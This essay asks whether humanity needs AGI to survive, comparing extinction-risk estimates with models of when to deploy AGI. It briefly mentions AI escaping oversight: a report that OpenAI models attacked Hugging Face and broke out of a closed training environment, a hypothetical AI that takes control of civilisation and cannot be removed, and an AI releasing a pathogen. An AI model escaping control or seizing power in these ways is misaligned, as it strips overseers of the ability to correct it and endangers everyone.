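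The speakers' warnings are also consistent with their hopes, just as a patient may need an operation and have good reason to fear it. But the warnings affect what "survival with AGI" would mean, especially for Musk. He told Patel that it would be "foolish to assume" people could keep control of machines with a million times their combined intelligence. He hopes that an AI built to understand the universe will keep humans because they are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that such an AI might find something else even more interesting, and Musk admitted that he was talking about probabilities.

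Even if Musk's hope comes true, people will survive but won't be in charge, and a permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe. Musk compares the best outcome to Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live very pleasantly alongside far more intelligent machines. Many people might accept that life, but Musk does not promise that humans would control it.

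## How likely is humanity to die out without AGI?

Humanity strictly needs AGI to survive the next hundred years only if, without it, the chance of extinction from dangers other than AI is close to 100%. Humans have lived with natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes for as long as the species has existed, and people can learn a lot from that record about how deadly they are. There is no such record for nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so people have to rely on much weaker evidence.

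### What 200,000 years of survival shows

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction based on how long humans have already survived. It takes this approach because nobody can measure the rate directly when humans have never gone extinct, and adding up the known hazards would miss any that scientists have yet to discover.

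Fossils suggest that a species faces a roughly constant risk of extinction over time. If μ is the yearly rate, the chance of lasting t years is:

P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

Fossils of anatomically modern humans go back about 200,000 years. If the extinction rate had been one in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. So the true rate is almost certainly lower. To find a ceiling, one decides how big a coincidence to allow and solves for μ. If survival was a one-in-a-million stroke of luck, then:

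μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year

| Length of the record | Ceiling if survival was a 1-in-10 chance | Ceiling if it was a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, a Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the whole genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

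The highest of these upper bounds, 1 in 14,000 a year, is only about 0.7% per century. The lowest is about 0.01% per century, and the true rate could be lower still.

### Can survivors trust their own record?

Anyone who does this calculation will find that their ancestors survived, because nobody would be around to do it if humans had died out. Suppose a species always needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science. Every scientist would then belong to a species that had survived at least that long, even if nearly all such species died out sooner. Scientists therefore couldn't use their species' survival over those 200,000 years to estimate its risk of extinction.

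Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the time a species needs to develop science probably varies. If extinction is very likely, the few species that develop science will mostly be those that did so quickly. In one of their examples, a species typically lasts 1,000 years but needs a million years on average to develop science. The few that succeed take only about 1,000 years, so their scientists look back on a short history. Humanity's long history is therefore evidence that the danger was low. In the simplest version of this model, correcting for the bias raises the ceiling from 1 in 14,000 to no more than about 1 in 12,000.

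The bias could be much larger if developing science early was practically impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt this, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is suggestive, but no group developed writing or science anywhere near that early.

Other species provide better evidence, because researchers can observe their extinction as well as their survival. The higher estimates for mammals are about 1.8 extinctions per million years for each species, or roughly a 1 in 550,000 chance of extinction each year. Humanity's extinct relatives typically lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, depending on how researchers correct for gaps in the fossil record. Both figures imply an annual risk far below the ceiling of 1 in 14,000.

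The ceiling covers only dangers that are no worse now than they were for early humans. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that natural disasters may interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. For example, governments might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. But modern conditions would have to make natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous before it posed a one in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction. Natural dangers cannot make extinction anywhere near certain within a century.

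### Estimates for man-made dangers

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his best guesses of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated the risk of extinction by 2100. Extinction included a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the institute listed many of Ord's figures alongside the tournament's, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* gives Ord's remaining figures.

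| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts on that danger: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | No figure | No figure |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | No figure | No figure |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
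| Other natural dangers | 0.01% | No figure | 0.0043% |
| Other man-made dangers, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 2% | No figure | No figure |
| Man-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 3.3% | No figure | No figure |

If the dangers are independent, Ord's figures combine to about a 9% risk of existential catastrophe, which leaves humanity a 91% chance of avoiding one. Its chance of avoiding extinction must be at least as high, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If all of them were three times too low, humanity would still have a 75% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If all were ten times too low, the chance would be about one in three. That is terrifying, but AGI would be strictly necessary for survival only if humanity's chance without it were near zero.

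The tournament's estimates of total extinction risk are lower, even though they include the risk from AI. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. None of these estimates supports the claim that humanity must have AGI to survive the next century.

Even with the figures for AI left out, a world without AGI could be safer or more dangerous than the table suggests, because people who estimate the danger of pandemics may expect AI to help terrorists make viruses or to help doctors stop them. But for strict necessity to be true, the estimates would have to be low only because people expect AGI to prevent a disaster that is otherwise almost certain. Ord, however, gave a low figure for nuclear war because he knew of no way for existing arsenals to kill everyone.

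Ord has not published new numbers for the separate dangers. In *The Precipice Revisited*, from February 2024, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while some changes had raised the risk from pandemics and others had lowered it. He said none of his figures had moved very far. The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity* still gives his total, including AI, as one in six, but calls it the chance of "civilizational collapse". Ord's figure does not include collapses from which people recover.

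### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the two groups argued for four months and could earn money by being persuasive, but neither changed the other's views much.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about what would follow a nuclear war than about whether one would happen. The experts saw an 8% chance by 2100 of a nuclear catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the superforecasters saw a 4% chance. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons differed by a factor of seven. Dividing the extinction risk by the catastrophe risk suggests that the experts expected about 7% of such catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with less than 2% for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the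 difference may come from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Nobody has been able to test the models of nuclear winter.

Past experience does not give a clear estimate of the chance of war either. Some forecasters counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Others counted none, because the bombings killed far less than a tenth of humanity or because the forecasters considered the Second World War exceptional. One team found that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

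The gap is widest for engineered pathogens, where the experts' figure is a hundred times the superforecasters'. But the experts' figure comes from only seven people, and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, cautions that they do not represent the field, partly because the institute had sought out people interested in existential risk. Two of their forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no biological attack to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet put the chance of an engineered pathogen wiping out humanity by 2100 at 1%. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If so, part of their 1% is a risk from AI.

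Both groups may be biased. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that focuses heavily on extinction. People who already think extinction is likely also have more reason to study it. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that were settled within about two years. Someone who usually predicts no dramatic change will be right most of the time on such questions, but may underrate the chance of an event that has never happened.

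In a survey of the public, people gave probability estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("one in so many") than in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities, but nobody had measured it. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* doubts that even someone who has studied these dangers for a decade can know the right order of magnitude.

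These numbers are the judgments of thoughtful people, not measurements, so we can't use them to tell whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%. They are more useful as evidence against a claim that the risk is close to 100%, which could be true only if both groups and Ord had missed something overwhelming.

### Killing billions and killing everyone

The low figures for extinction do not rule out very high death tolls. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a model in which more than five billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Another team of scientists expects much less smoke and milder effects. Even in the worse case, around three billion people would survive the war and its famine. Many people live in the southern hemisphere or on remote islands, far from any likely target.

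The danger from nuclear war could grow. The world has about 12,500 warheads, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s, but Ord expects the number to rise. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026, and funding for arms control work had collapsed. Ord's point was that there is no known way for nuclear war to cause extinction, but he was considering the arsenals of 2024, and the point may not hold for much larger ones.

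To cause human extinction, a natural disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost everyone it reached. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Even the epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas left survivors, though by one estimate they killed about 90% of the indigenous people.

Engineered pathogens are more worrying because their makers could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. An infection might spread for months without symptoms and reach most of humanity before anyone noticed. In 2024 leading biologists called for an end to efforts to create "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, which could infect plants and animals as well as people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins nevertheless cite work describing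 the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen as extremely low, whereas Ord's estimate is one in 30.

Defences have improved too. Before Covid, new vaccines usually took many years to develop, but several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. Ord also has high hopes for cleaner indoor air and for genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar germs, neither of which requires AGI.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think several disasters together are more likely to cause extinction than any single one. For example, a nuclear war might leave survivors without the hospitals or laboratories they would need to fight a pandemic. Estimates made for each danger separately can miss such combinations, which is a good reason to doubt totals like 9%. But nobody has shown that combinations would raise the total close to 100%.

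### Is climate change an extinction risk?

Hassabis said society needed AI to deal with climate change and disease. Climate change will probably bring worse droughts, floods, heatwaves and famines, and could kill enormous numbers of people. To cause extinction directly, it would have to make almost the whole planet uninhabitable.

How hot the planet gets depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit and how strongly the climate responds. A rough formula for the eventual warming is:

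Warming ≈ S × log₂(C / 280)

C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 280 is its level before industrialisation. S is climate sensitivity, the warming from each doubling of C. For about 40 years, scientists thought S was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. In its sixth and latest assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed this range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, and gave a 95% chance that S is below 5°C. Ord adds that emissions are no longer following the worst of the IPCC's standard paths, and are heading between the two lowest of the original four paths.

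Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention an older, rough suggestion of a 1% chance that the planet will warm by 20°C, which would make most of it too hot for people. Even if each doubling of carbon dioxide warmed the planet by 5°C, that much warming would require four doublings from the preindustrial level, to about 4,500 parts per million, which is more than ten times the present level.

However, the formula could fail at high temperatures because it assumes that every doubling has the same effect. In one model, clouds that cool the Earth break up at about 1,300 parts per million, which adds another 8°C. Thawing permafrost might also release methane and cause further warming. A reader commenting on *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that the IPCC now expects some kinds of serious damage at temperatures about a degree lower than before, but still thought the reduced chance of extreme warming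 mattered more.

Luke Kemp and colleagues, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins discuss, call the worst outcomes of climate change "dangerously unexplored" and argue that it could make other threats worse. For instance, hunger and migration might increase the risk of nuclear war. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. These views are compatible, because Kemp and colleagues are asking for more research on the worst cases, which could show that a small risk is larger than people think. The evidence so far is a strong reason to cut emissions, but it does not suggest that climate change will wipe out humanity this century.

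### Falling birth rates and stagnation

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that research increasingly suggests the world's population will peak and begin to fall within this century. For decades people had worried that it would grow until civilisation collapsed. Low birth rates, which Elon Musk regards as a threat to civilisation, would take an extremely long time to cause extinction.

A population stays steady at about 2.1 children per woman. If every country settled at 1.4, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the one before. Starting from eight billion people, the population would fall below 5,000 after about 35 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

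Birth rates would also have to stay low in every community for all that time. If a group of one million people and their descendants averaged three children per woman, the group would number more than a billion after 20 generations. A physical cause of infertility would be harder to escape. Some researchers have linked certain chemicals to declining fertility, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it is premature to call these chemicals an extinction threat.

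The strongest argument for worrying about population decline is that fewer people means fewer researchers, so the economy and science might stagnate. Humanity could then spend centuries with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses but without good defences against them. AGI could help by doing the work of the missing researchers.

But stagnation would also delay new weapons. Apart from AI, most of the risk in Ord's estimates comes from engineered pandemics and from technologies that do not exist yet or that nobody has thought of. Stagnation would make extinction more likely if it held back defences more than weapons, and there is no good way to measure that. At most, this argument is a reason to think that AGI would improve humanity's chances.

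### What changes over many centuries

A small risk per century can become a very large one over many centuries if it never falls. If r is the risk per century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table uses three rough figures for the risk without AI. The first two are the tournament's totals minus its AI estimates, which is approximate because medians do not add up exactly. The third is the total of Ord's estimates, which covers more than extinction.

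| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 5,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (superforecasters) | 94% | 74% | 55% |
| 3% (experts) | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 9% (Ord) | 39% | 1% | Less than 0.01% |

If the risk stayed at 9% per century, humanity would almost certainly meet disaster within 5,000 years. This is the strongest argument that humanity needs some great change to survive, but there is no reason to expect the risk to stay constant for that long. If it started at 9% and halved every century, humanity would have about an 83% chance of surviving man-made dangers indefinitely.

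Ord hopes for "existential security", in which humanity has lowered the risk and keeps it low. He thinks that treaties, institutions and a stronger sense of moral responsibility could make substantial progress towards it within decades. AGI might help too, but it would be necessary only if every other way of lowering the risk failed. Even then, if the danger built up over thousands of years, people would have a long time to learn to build AGI safely.

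## When would building AGI raise humanity's chance of survival?

Humanity will probably survive the next century without AGI, but it might be more likely to survive with it. That depends on whether AGI would remove more danger than it added. A simple comparison over a fixed period needs three numbers:

- p is the risk of catastrophe from all other causes if nobody builds AGI.
- r is the share of that risk that AGI would remove if it worked as intended.
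- a is the risk that AGI itself causes a catastrophe.

Without AGI, humanity's chance of survival is 1 − p. With AGI, people have to survive its arrival and then whatever remains of the other dangers, so the chance is (1 − a)(1 − (1 − r)p). AGI improves the odds only if:

a < rp / (1 − (1 − r)p)

If AGI removed every other danger, r would be 1 and the test would be whether a is smaller than p. Any a above zero would fail the test if AGI removed none of them. The value of r could also be negative, for example if AGI increased the other dangers by helping more people to make viruses than to stop them.

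### The test with Ord's figures

Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6 in total and 1 in 10 from AI. If the dangers are independent, (1 − 1/10)(1 − p) = 5/6, which makes p about 7.4%. (His separate figures for the other dangers combine to about 9%. He rounded all his figures, so they don't fit together exactly.)

Ord's figures imply a 10% risk from building AGI and a 92.6% chance that humanity would get through the century without it. On those figures, building AGI would lower humanity's chance of survival to 90%, even if AGI removed all the other dangers.

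The result can change over a longer period. At the same rate of risk, humanity's chance of surviving three centuries without AGI is 0.926³, or about 79.4%. That is well below 90%, so building AGI would raise the chance of survival in this case.

| How long the other dangers last | p | AGI helps if a is below (AGI removes all of p) | AGI helps if a is below (AGI removes half of p) |
|---|---|---|---|
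| One century | 7.4% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Three centuries at the same rate | 20.6% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| Indefinitely, but halving every century | 14.1% | 14.1% | 7.6% |

### State risks, step risks and waiting

The period matters because humanity would face the danger of building AGI once, while the other dangers keep adding up. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it, so an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition. Living in a house with faulty wiring is a state risk, and rewiring it yourself is a step risk.

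Waiting increases a state risk but can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare. Suppose that 50 years of safety research would cut the risk from AGI from 10% to 5%, and that AGI would then remove every other danger. Using Ord's figures, humanity would have about a 96.2% chance of surviving the 50 years and a 95% chance of surviving AGI, or 91.4% overall, compared with 90% if it built AGI at once. Waiting helps only if it reduces the risk from AGI to less than about 6.5%. If the risk fell only to 8%, the overall chance would be 88.5%, which is worse than building AGI at once.

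Never building AGI still gives the best chance of surviving the first century, at 92.6%. But that chance keeps falling in later centuries, whereas the 91.4% would stay the same because this hypothetical AGI has ended all the other dangers.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) calculates how long to wait before launching AGI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than that year's risk from other causes, which is about 0.08% on Ord's figures. If the danger from AGI started at 10% and halved every 50 years, the best wait would be about 46 years.

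Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people to accept even more. A safety technique that cut the risk from 40% to 20% might then do harm, by leading a company to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks. This is right if waiting reduces the AI risk by a certain proportion, since halving a 10% risk removes five percentage points, while halving a 1% risk removes only half a point. But if waiting does not reduce a high risk, there is no point in delaying AGI, though there may be a good reason never to build it. Delay could even raise the risk. McAleese mentions a "hardware overhang", in which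 computers keep improving while AI research is paused, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the research resumes.

### How dangerous do people think AGI is?

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI range from less than 1% to nearly 100%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median expert put it at 3%. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% for the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Demis Hassabis has said that nobody knows enough to put a number on the risk.

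Comparing one person's a with another person's p is misleading, because a generally pessimistic person will give high figures for both. The table uses each source's own figures where they exist, and assumes that AGI removes all other dangers.

| Source | a | p | Does AGI pass over the period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (extinction by 2100) | 0.4% | 0.6% | Yes, narrowly |
| Experts in the tournament (extinction by 2100) | 3% | 3% | About even |
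| AI researchers (extinction or severe loss of power) | 5% | No figure | Unclear |
| Ord (existential catastrophe within 100 years) | 10% | 7.4% | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (if anyone builds superintelligence) | Nearly 100% | No figure | No |

The superforecasters worry least about AI, and by their estimates AGI could slightly improve humanity's chance of survival. But they also think the other threats to survival are very small, so AGI could add at most about 0.2 percentage points.

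Even that result is doubtful. Forecasters in the tournament estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, allowing for the possibility that nobody builds AGI by then, but the formula uses the risk if somebody does. If a superforecaster thought there was only a 50% chance of AGI by 2100, a 0.4% overall risk would imply a 0.8% risk given AGI, and AGI would fail the test.

The three numbers must also be estimated for the same machine. Combining a low a for an AGI about as capable as a good scientist with a high r for a superintelligence would make AGI look far better than either machine would be. The first machine could lead to the second, though. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave a median 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching the human level.

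If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about a, the other numbers don't matter. Most other estimates of a and p are close enough together that the answer depends on how much AGI would protect people, how long the other dangers would last without it, and how quickly safety research would reduce the danger of building it. There is even less evidence about these three factors than about a.

### Does faster progress make the world safer?

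Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technological progress is often not the cautious choice, even though progress created nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. They argue that the world is already dangerous and that further progress may make it safer.

Their model gives the world a yearly risk, or hazard, that depends on its level of technology. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives a total, X, and the chance of surviving forever is:

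P(survive) = e^(−X)

If technology stopped advancing, the hazard would stay the same each year, so X, the total hazard over time, would grow without limit and humanity would eventually die out. If technology advanced faster, the world would spend less time at each dangerous level. Suppose a dangerous period of technological development would take 100 years at the present speed, with a hazard of 0.1% a year. X would be 0.1, and humanity's chance of surviving the period would be about 90%. At twice the speed, the period would take 50 years, X would be 0.05 and the chance of survival would be about 95%.

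Faster progress could raise the hazard for a few years and still lower the total hazard over time. If that total is infinite, however, humanity will die out whether or not progress speeds up temporarily.

This covers only state risks. In the same model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the dangers of research itself, such as an accident in a virus laboratory or the launch of an unfamiliar AI system, as transition risks, another name for step risks. They let the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). Here is what that would do to the same 100-year stretch:

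| Kind of danger | X at the present speed | X at double speed | Chance of survival at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk only (ζ = 0) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Every discovery carries a fixed risk (ζ = 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Discoveries are riskier when they come together (ζ = 2) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 82% |

The launch of AGI could resemble the last row. If several companies tested powerful new systems at once, the people responsible for safety would have less time for each system and fewer chances to learn from one before the next arrived.

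Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider what governments do. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. Risk could then rise at first and later fall, in an upside-down U that economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would bring the safer part of the curve sooner.

But this assumes that governments choose the best policy. If safety measures follow a fixed timetable, faster progress can increase the risk. If a treaty on engineered viruses takes 30 years to negotiate, it would be ready in time for a technology that arrives in 40 years, but not for one that arrives in 20. In their 2024 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase the risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration contributes directly to the danger.

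Both exceptions plausibly apply to AGI. Safety research lags behind capability, and companies say competition makes it hard to slow down alone. The general result also concerns speeding up all technology together, including safety technology. AGI might have that effect once it existed, but a race to build it mainly speeds up AI.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the speed of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) concludes from this that waiting for the world to become safer is misguided. That goes too far, since *Strategy* itself quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that growth can be too fast. Their paper is a good argument against stopping technological progress forever, but it falls well short of showing that building AGI soon would make people safer.

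### Would the danger stay low afterwards?

AGI is most valuable for survival if humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a safe one. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) doubts that the safe period is coming.

He notes that people who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall. He examines three:

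- **Wisdom.** Ord and Sagan hope humanity will learn to handle its power. Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen. If nations cared about all of humanity and not only their own citizens, for example, each of the largest would be protecting at most about twenty times as many people, but he thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.
- **Wealth.** This is the Kuznets curve in Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the growth model. Thorstad replies that most of the danger comes from technology and not from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous itself. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Countries also have a reason to leave the cost of protecting the world to each other.
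- **Settling space.** Colonies would protect humanity mainly from natural disasters, which make up very little of Ord's total. An engineered disease or a hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars.

These objections are strong against anyone who thinks humanity will become safe by itself. They do not refute the case for AGI, because Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period. He mentions one version of that argument, in which a single entity takes control of civilisation and manages every risk.

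In that version, r and a can depend closely on each other. To stop anyone anywhere from making a deadly virus, an AI system would need enormous control over people. If it did what people wanted, r would be close to 1. If it did not, and nobody could remove it, the loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody lived. A less powerful system would be safer but would leave more of the other dangers in place.

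A more modest AGI could still help over a long period. If the risk of extinction is q in every century, humanity can expect to complete (1 − q)/q more centuries. With Ord's 7.4%, that is 12.5. If AGI had a 10% chance of killing everyone but otherwise halved the risk in every later century, the expected number would be 0.9 × 26, or 23.4. Building it would lengthen humanity's expected future even though it would reduce the chance of surviving the first century.

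That calculation assumes the risk would otherwise stay at 7.4% forever. If better treaties, vaccines and institutions would lower it, humanity has less to gain from AGI.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when people should accept a risk of extinction for faster economic growth. In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

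A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and AGI would make everyone richer if it did not kill them. Let c be income as a multiple of today's. On one view, every tenfold rise in income adds the same amount of wellbeing, so a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c). On another, extra income soon adds very little, and a year is worth 7 − 1/c. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking for each gain.

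| Income after AGI | Every tenfold rise matters equally | Extra income soon stops mattering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times today's | 43% | 14% |
| Unlimited | Nearly 100% | 14% |

On the first view, enough money justifies almost any risk, while on the second, no amount justifies a risk above about 14%. Most people find that a second million dollars matters less than the first, but nobody has experienced incomes a hundred times today's, so it's hard to know which column is closer to the truth.

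Neither column shows that AGI would help humanity survive. Anyone who takes the bet in this example accepts a lower chance of survival in return for a richer life. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models of this kind for treating economic stagnation as perfectly safe. Adding the other dangers would make AGI more attractive, but the argument would then depend on p and r again.

Jones's answer also changes if AI reduces ordinary deaths through better medicine. People should then accept a much larger total risk, because as they gain more of each, extra money loses value faster than extra years of life. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model by letting people pause AI while they make it safer. In August 2025, Houlden announced that an error in his code had given wrong answers about when to pause, and that with the error corrected, pausing is the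 better choice in some cases.

### What is best for people alive today?

Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and without a dramatic advance in medicine, nearly everyone now alive will die within a century or so.

This is true of individuals but not of humanity, which survives because people have children. Bostrom says explicitly that he considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves the survival of future generations for other work. His sentence is therefore not evidence that humanity needs AGI.

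His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average person would live another 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x increases average remaining life if:

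(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AGI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure is so high because the prize is enormous, but people may not value extra years in proportion to their number. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. His fairly mild correction for this lowers the limit in the simple choice only to about 93%.

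The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certainty that 97% of people die, because average life expectancy is the same in both cases. But the second case is much better for the survival of the species, since it would leave about 240 million people who could rebuild.

People can also launch AGI later, once it is safer. Bostrom assumes that the danger from AGI falls by the same percentage each year, and finds the launch date that gives living people the longest expected lives. We can use the same method to find the date that gives humanity the best chance of survival. In this example, the danger from AGI starts at 50%, the other existential risks add up to Ord's 7.4% per century, and a successful AGI ends those other risks.

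| Yearly fall in the danger from AGI | Best wait for people now alive | Danger at that launch | Best wait for humanity's survival | Danger at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 194 years | 7% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 40 years | 0.7% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 9 years | 0.1% |

The dates differ because the average person in this model has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting, about thirty times humanity's yearly risk of an existential catastrophe. If safety research reduced the danger from AGI by 10% a year, launching after nine years would give people now alive an expected 910 more years each and humanity an 81% chance of survival. Launching after 40 years would raise humanity's chance to 96%, but more than half of the people now alive would have died before AGI arrived, and their expected remaining life, counted from today, would fall to about 530 years.

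The interests of living people and of humanity conflict most in the slowest case, when safety research makes little progress. Living people then do better to risk building AGI at once, because most of them would die before the danger fell very far, while humanity does better to wait almost two centuries. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays could be best if future generations count and the delay reduces existential risk.

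Interests also differ among people alive today. Suppose again that AGI would add 20 years to a life. Someone with ten years left would live longer on average by accepting any risk below 67%, but for someone with 60 years left the risk would have to be below 25%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch, but that old people may prefer a later one for their grandchildren's sake.

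Caring about grandchildren is part of a wider objection that ordinary people want more than a long life for themselves. A reader raised this objection in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, and the reply was that the paper examines only one part of a fuller moral view. That is fair, but it means that people alive today would not choose a 97% risk if they also wanted humanity to continue.

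The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom's advice is more cautious. He suggests moving quickly until AGI is technically possible, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest at that stage, because researchers could study the real system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push research underground or into the military, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

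A late pause works only if researchers can study a dangerous system without letting it escape, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a closed training environment. Researchers also need good tests, and those in Bostrom's own model usually cannot distinguish a 10% danger from a 20% one. Such tests might be good enough for someone willing to launch at a 19% danger, but someone trying to protect the species would need to recognise a danger below 1%.

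Treatments that slowed ageing would reduce the conflict between living people and future generations, because living people would have much less to lose by waiting until AGI was safe enough for humanity as a whole. Ordinary research or narrower AI might produce such treatments. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for AGI with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten.

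## Could humanity protect itself without AGI if rivals keep building it?

Most of the dangers that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk want AI to deal with already have other remedies, and some work well. An advocate of AGI can accept this and still argue that careful people must build it, because careless or hostile people will build it anyway. Better vaccines and cheaper solar panels don't weaken that argument, because the danger is AGI itself.

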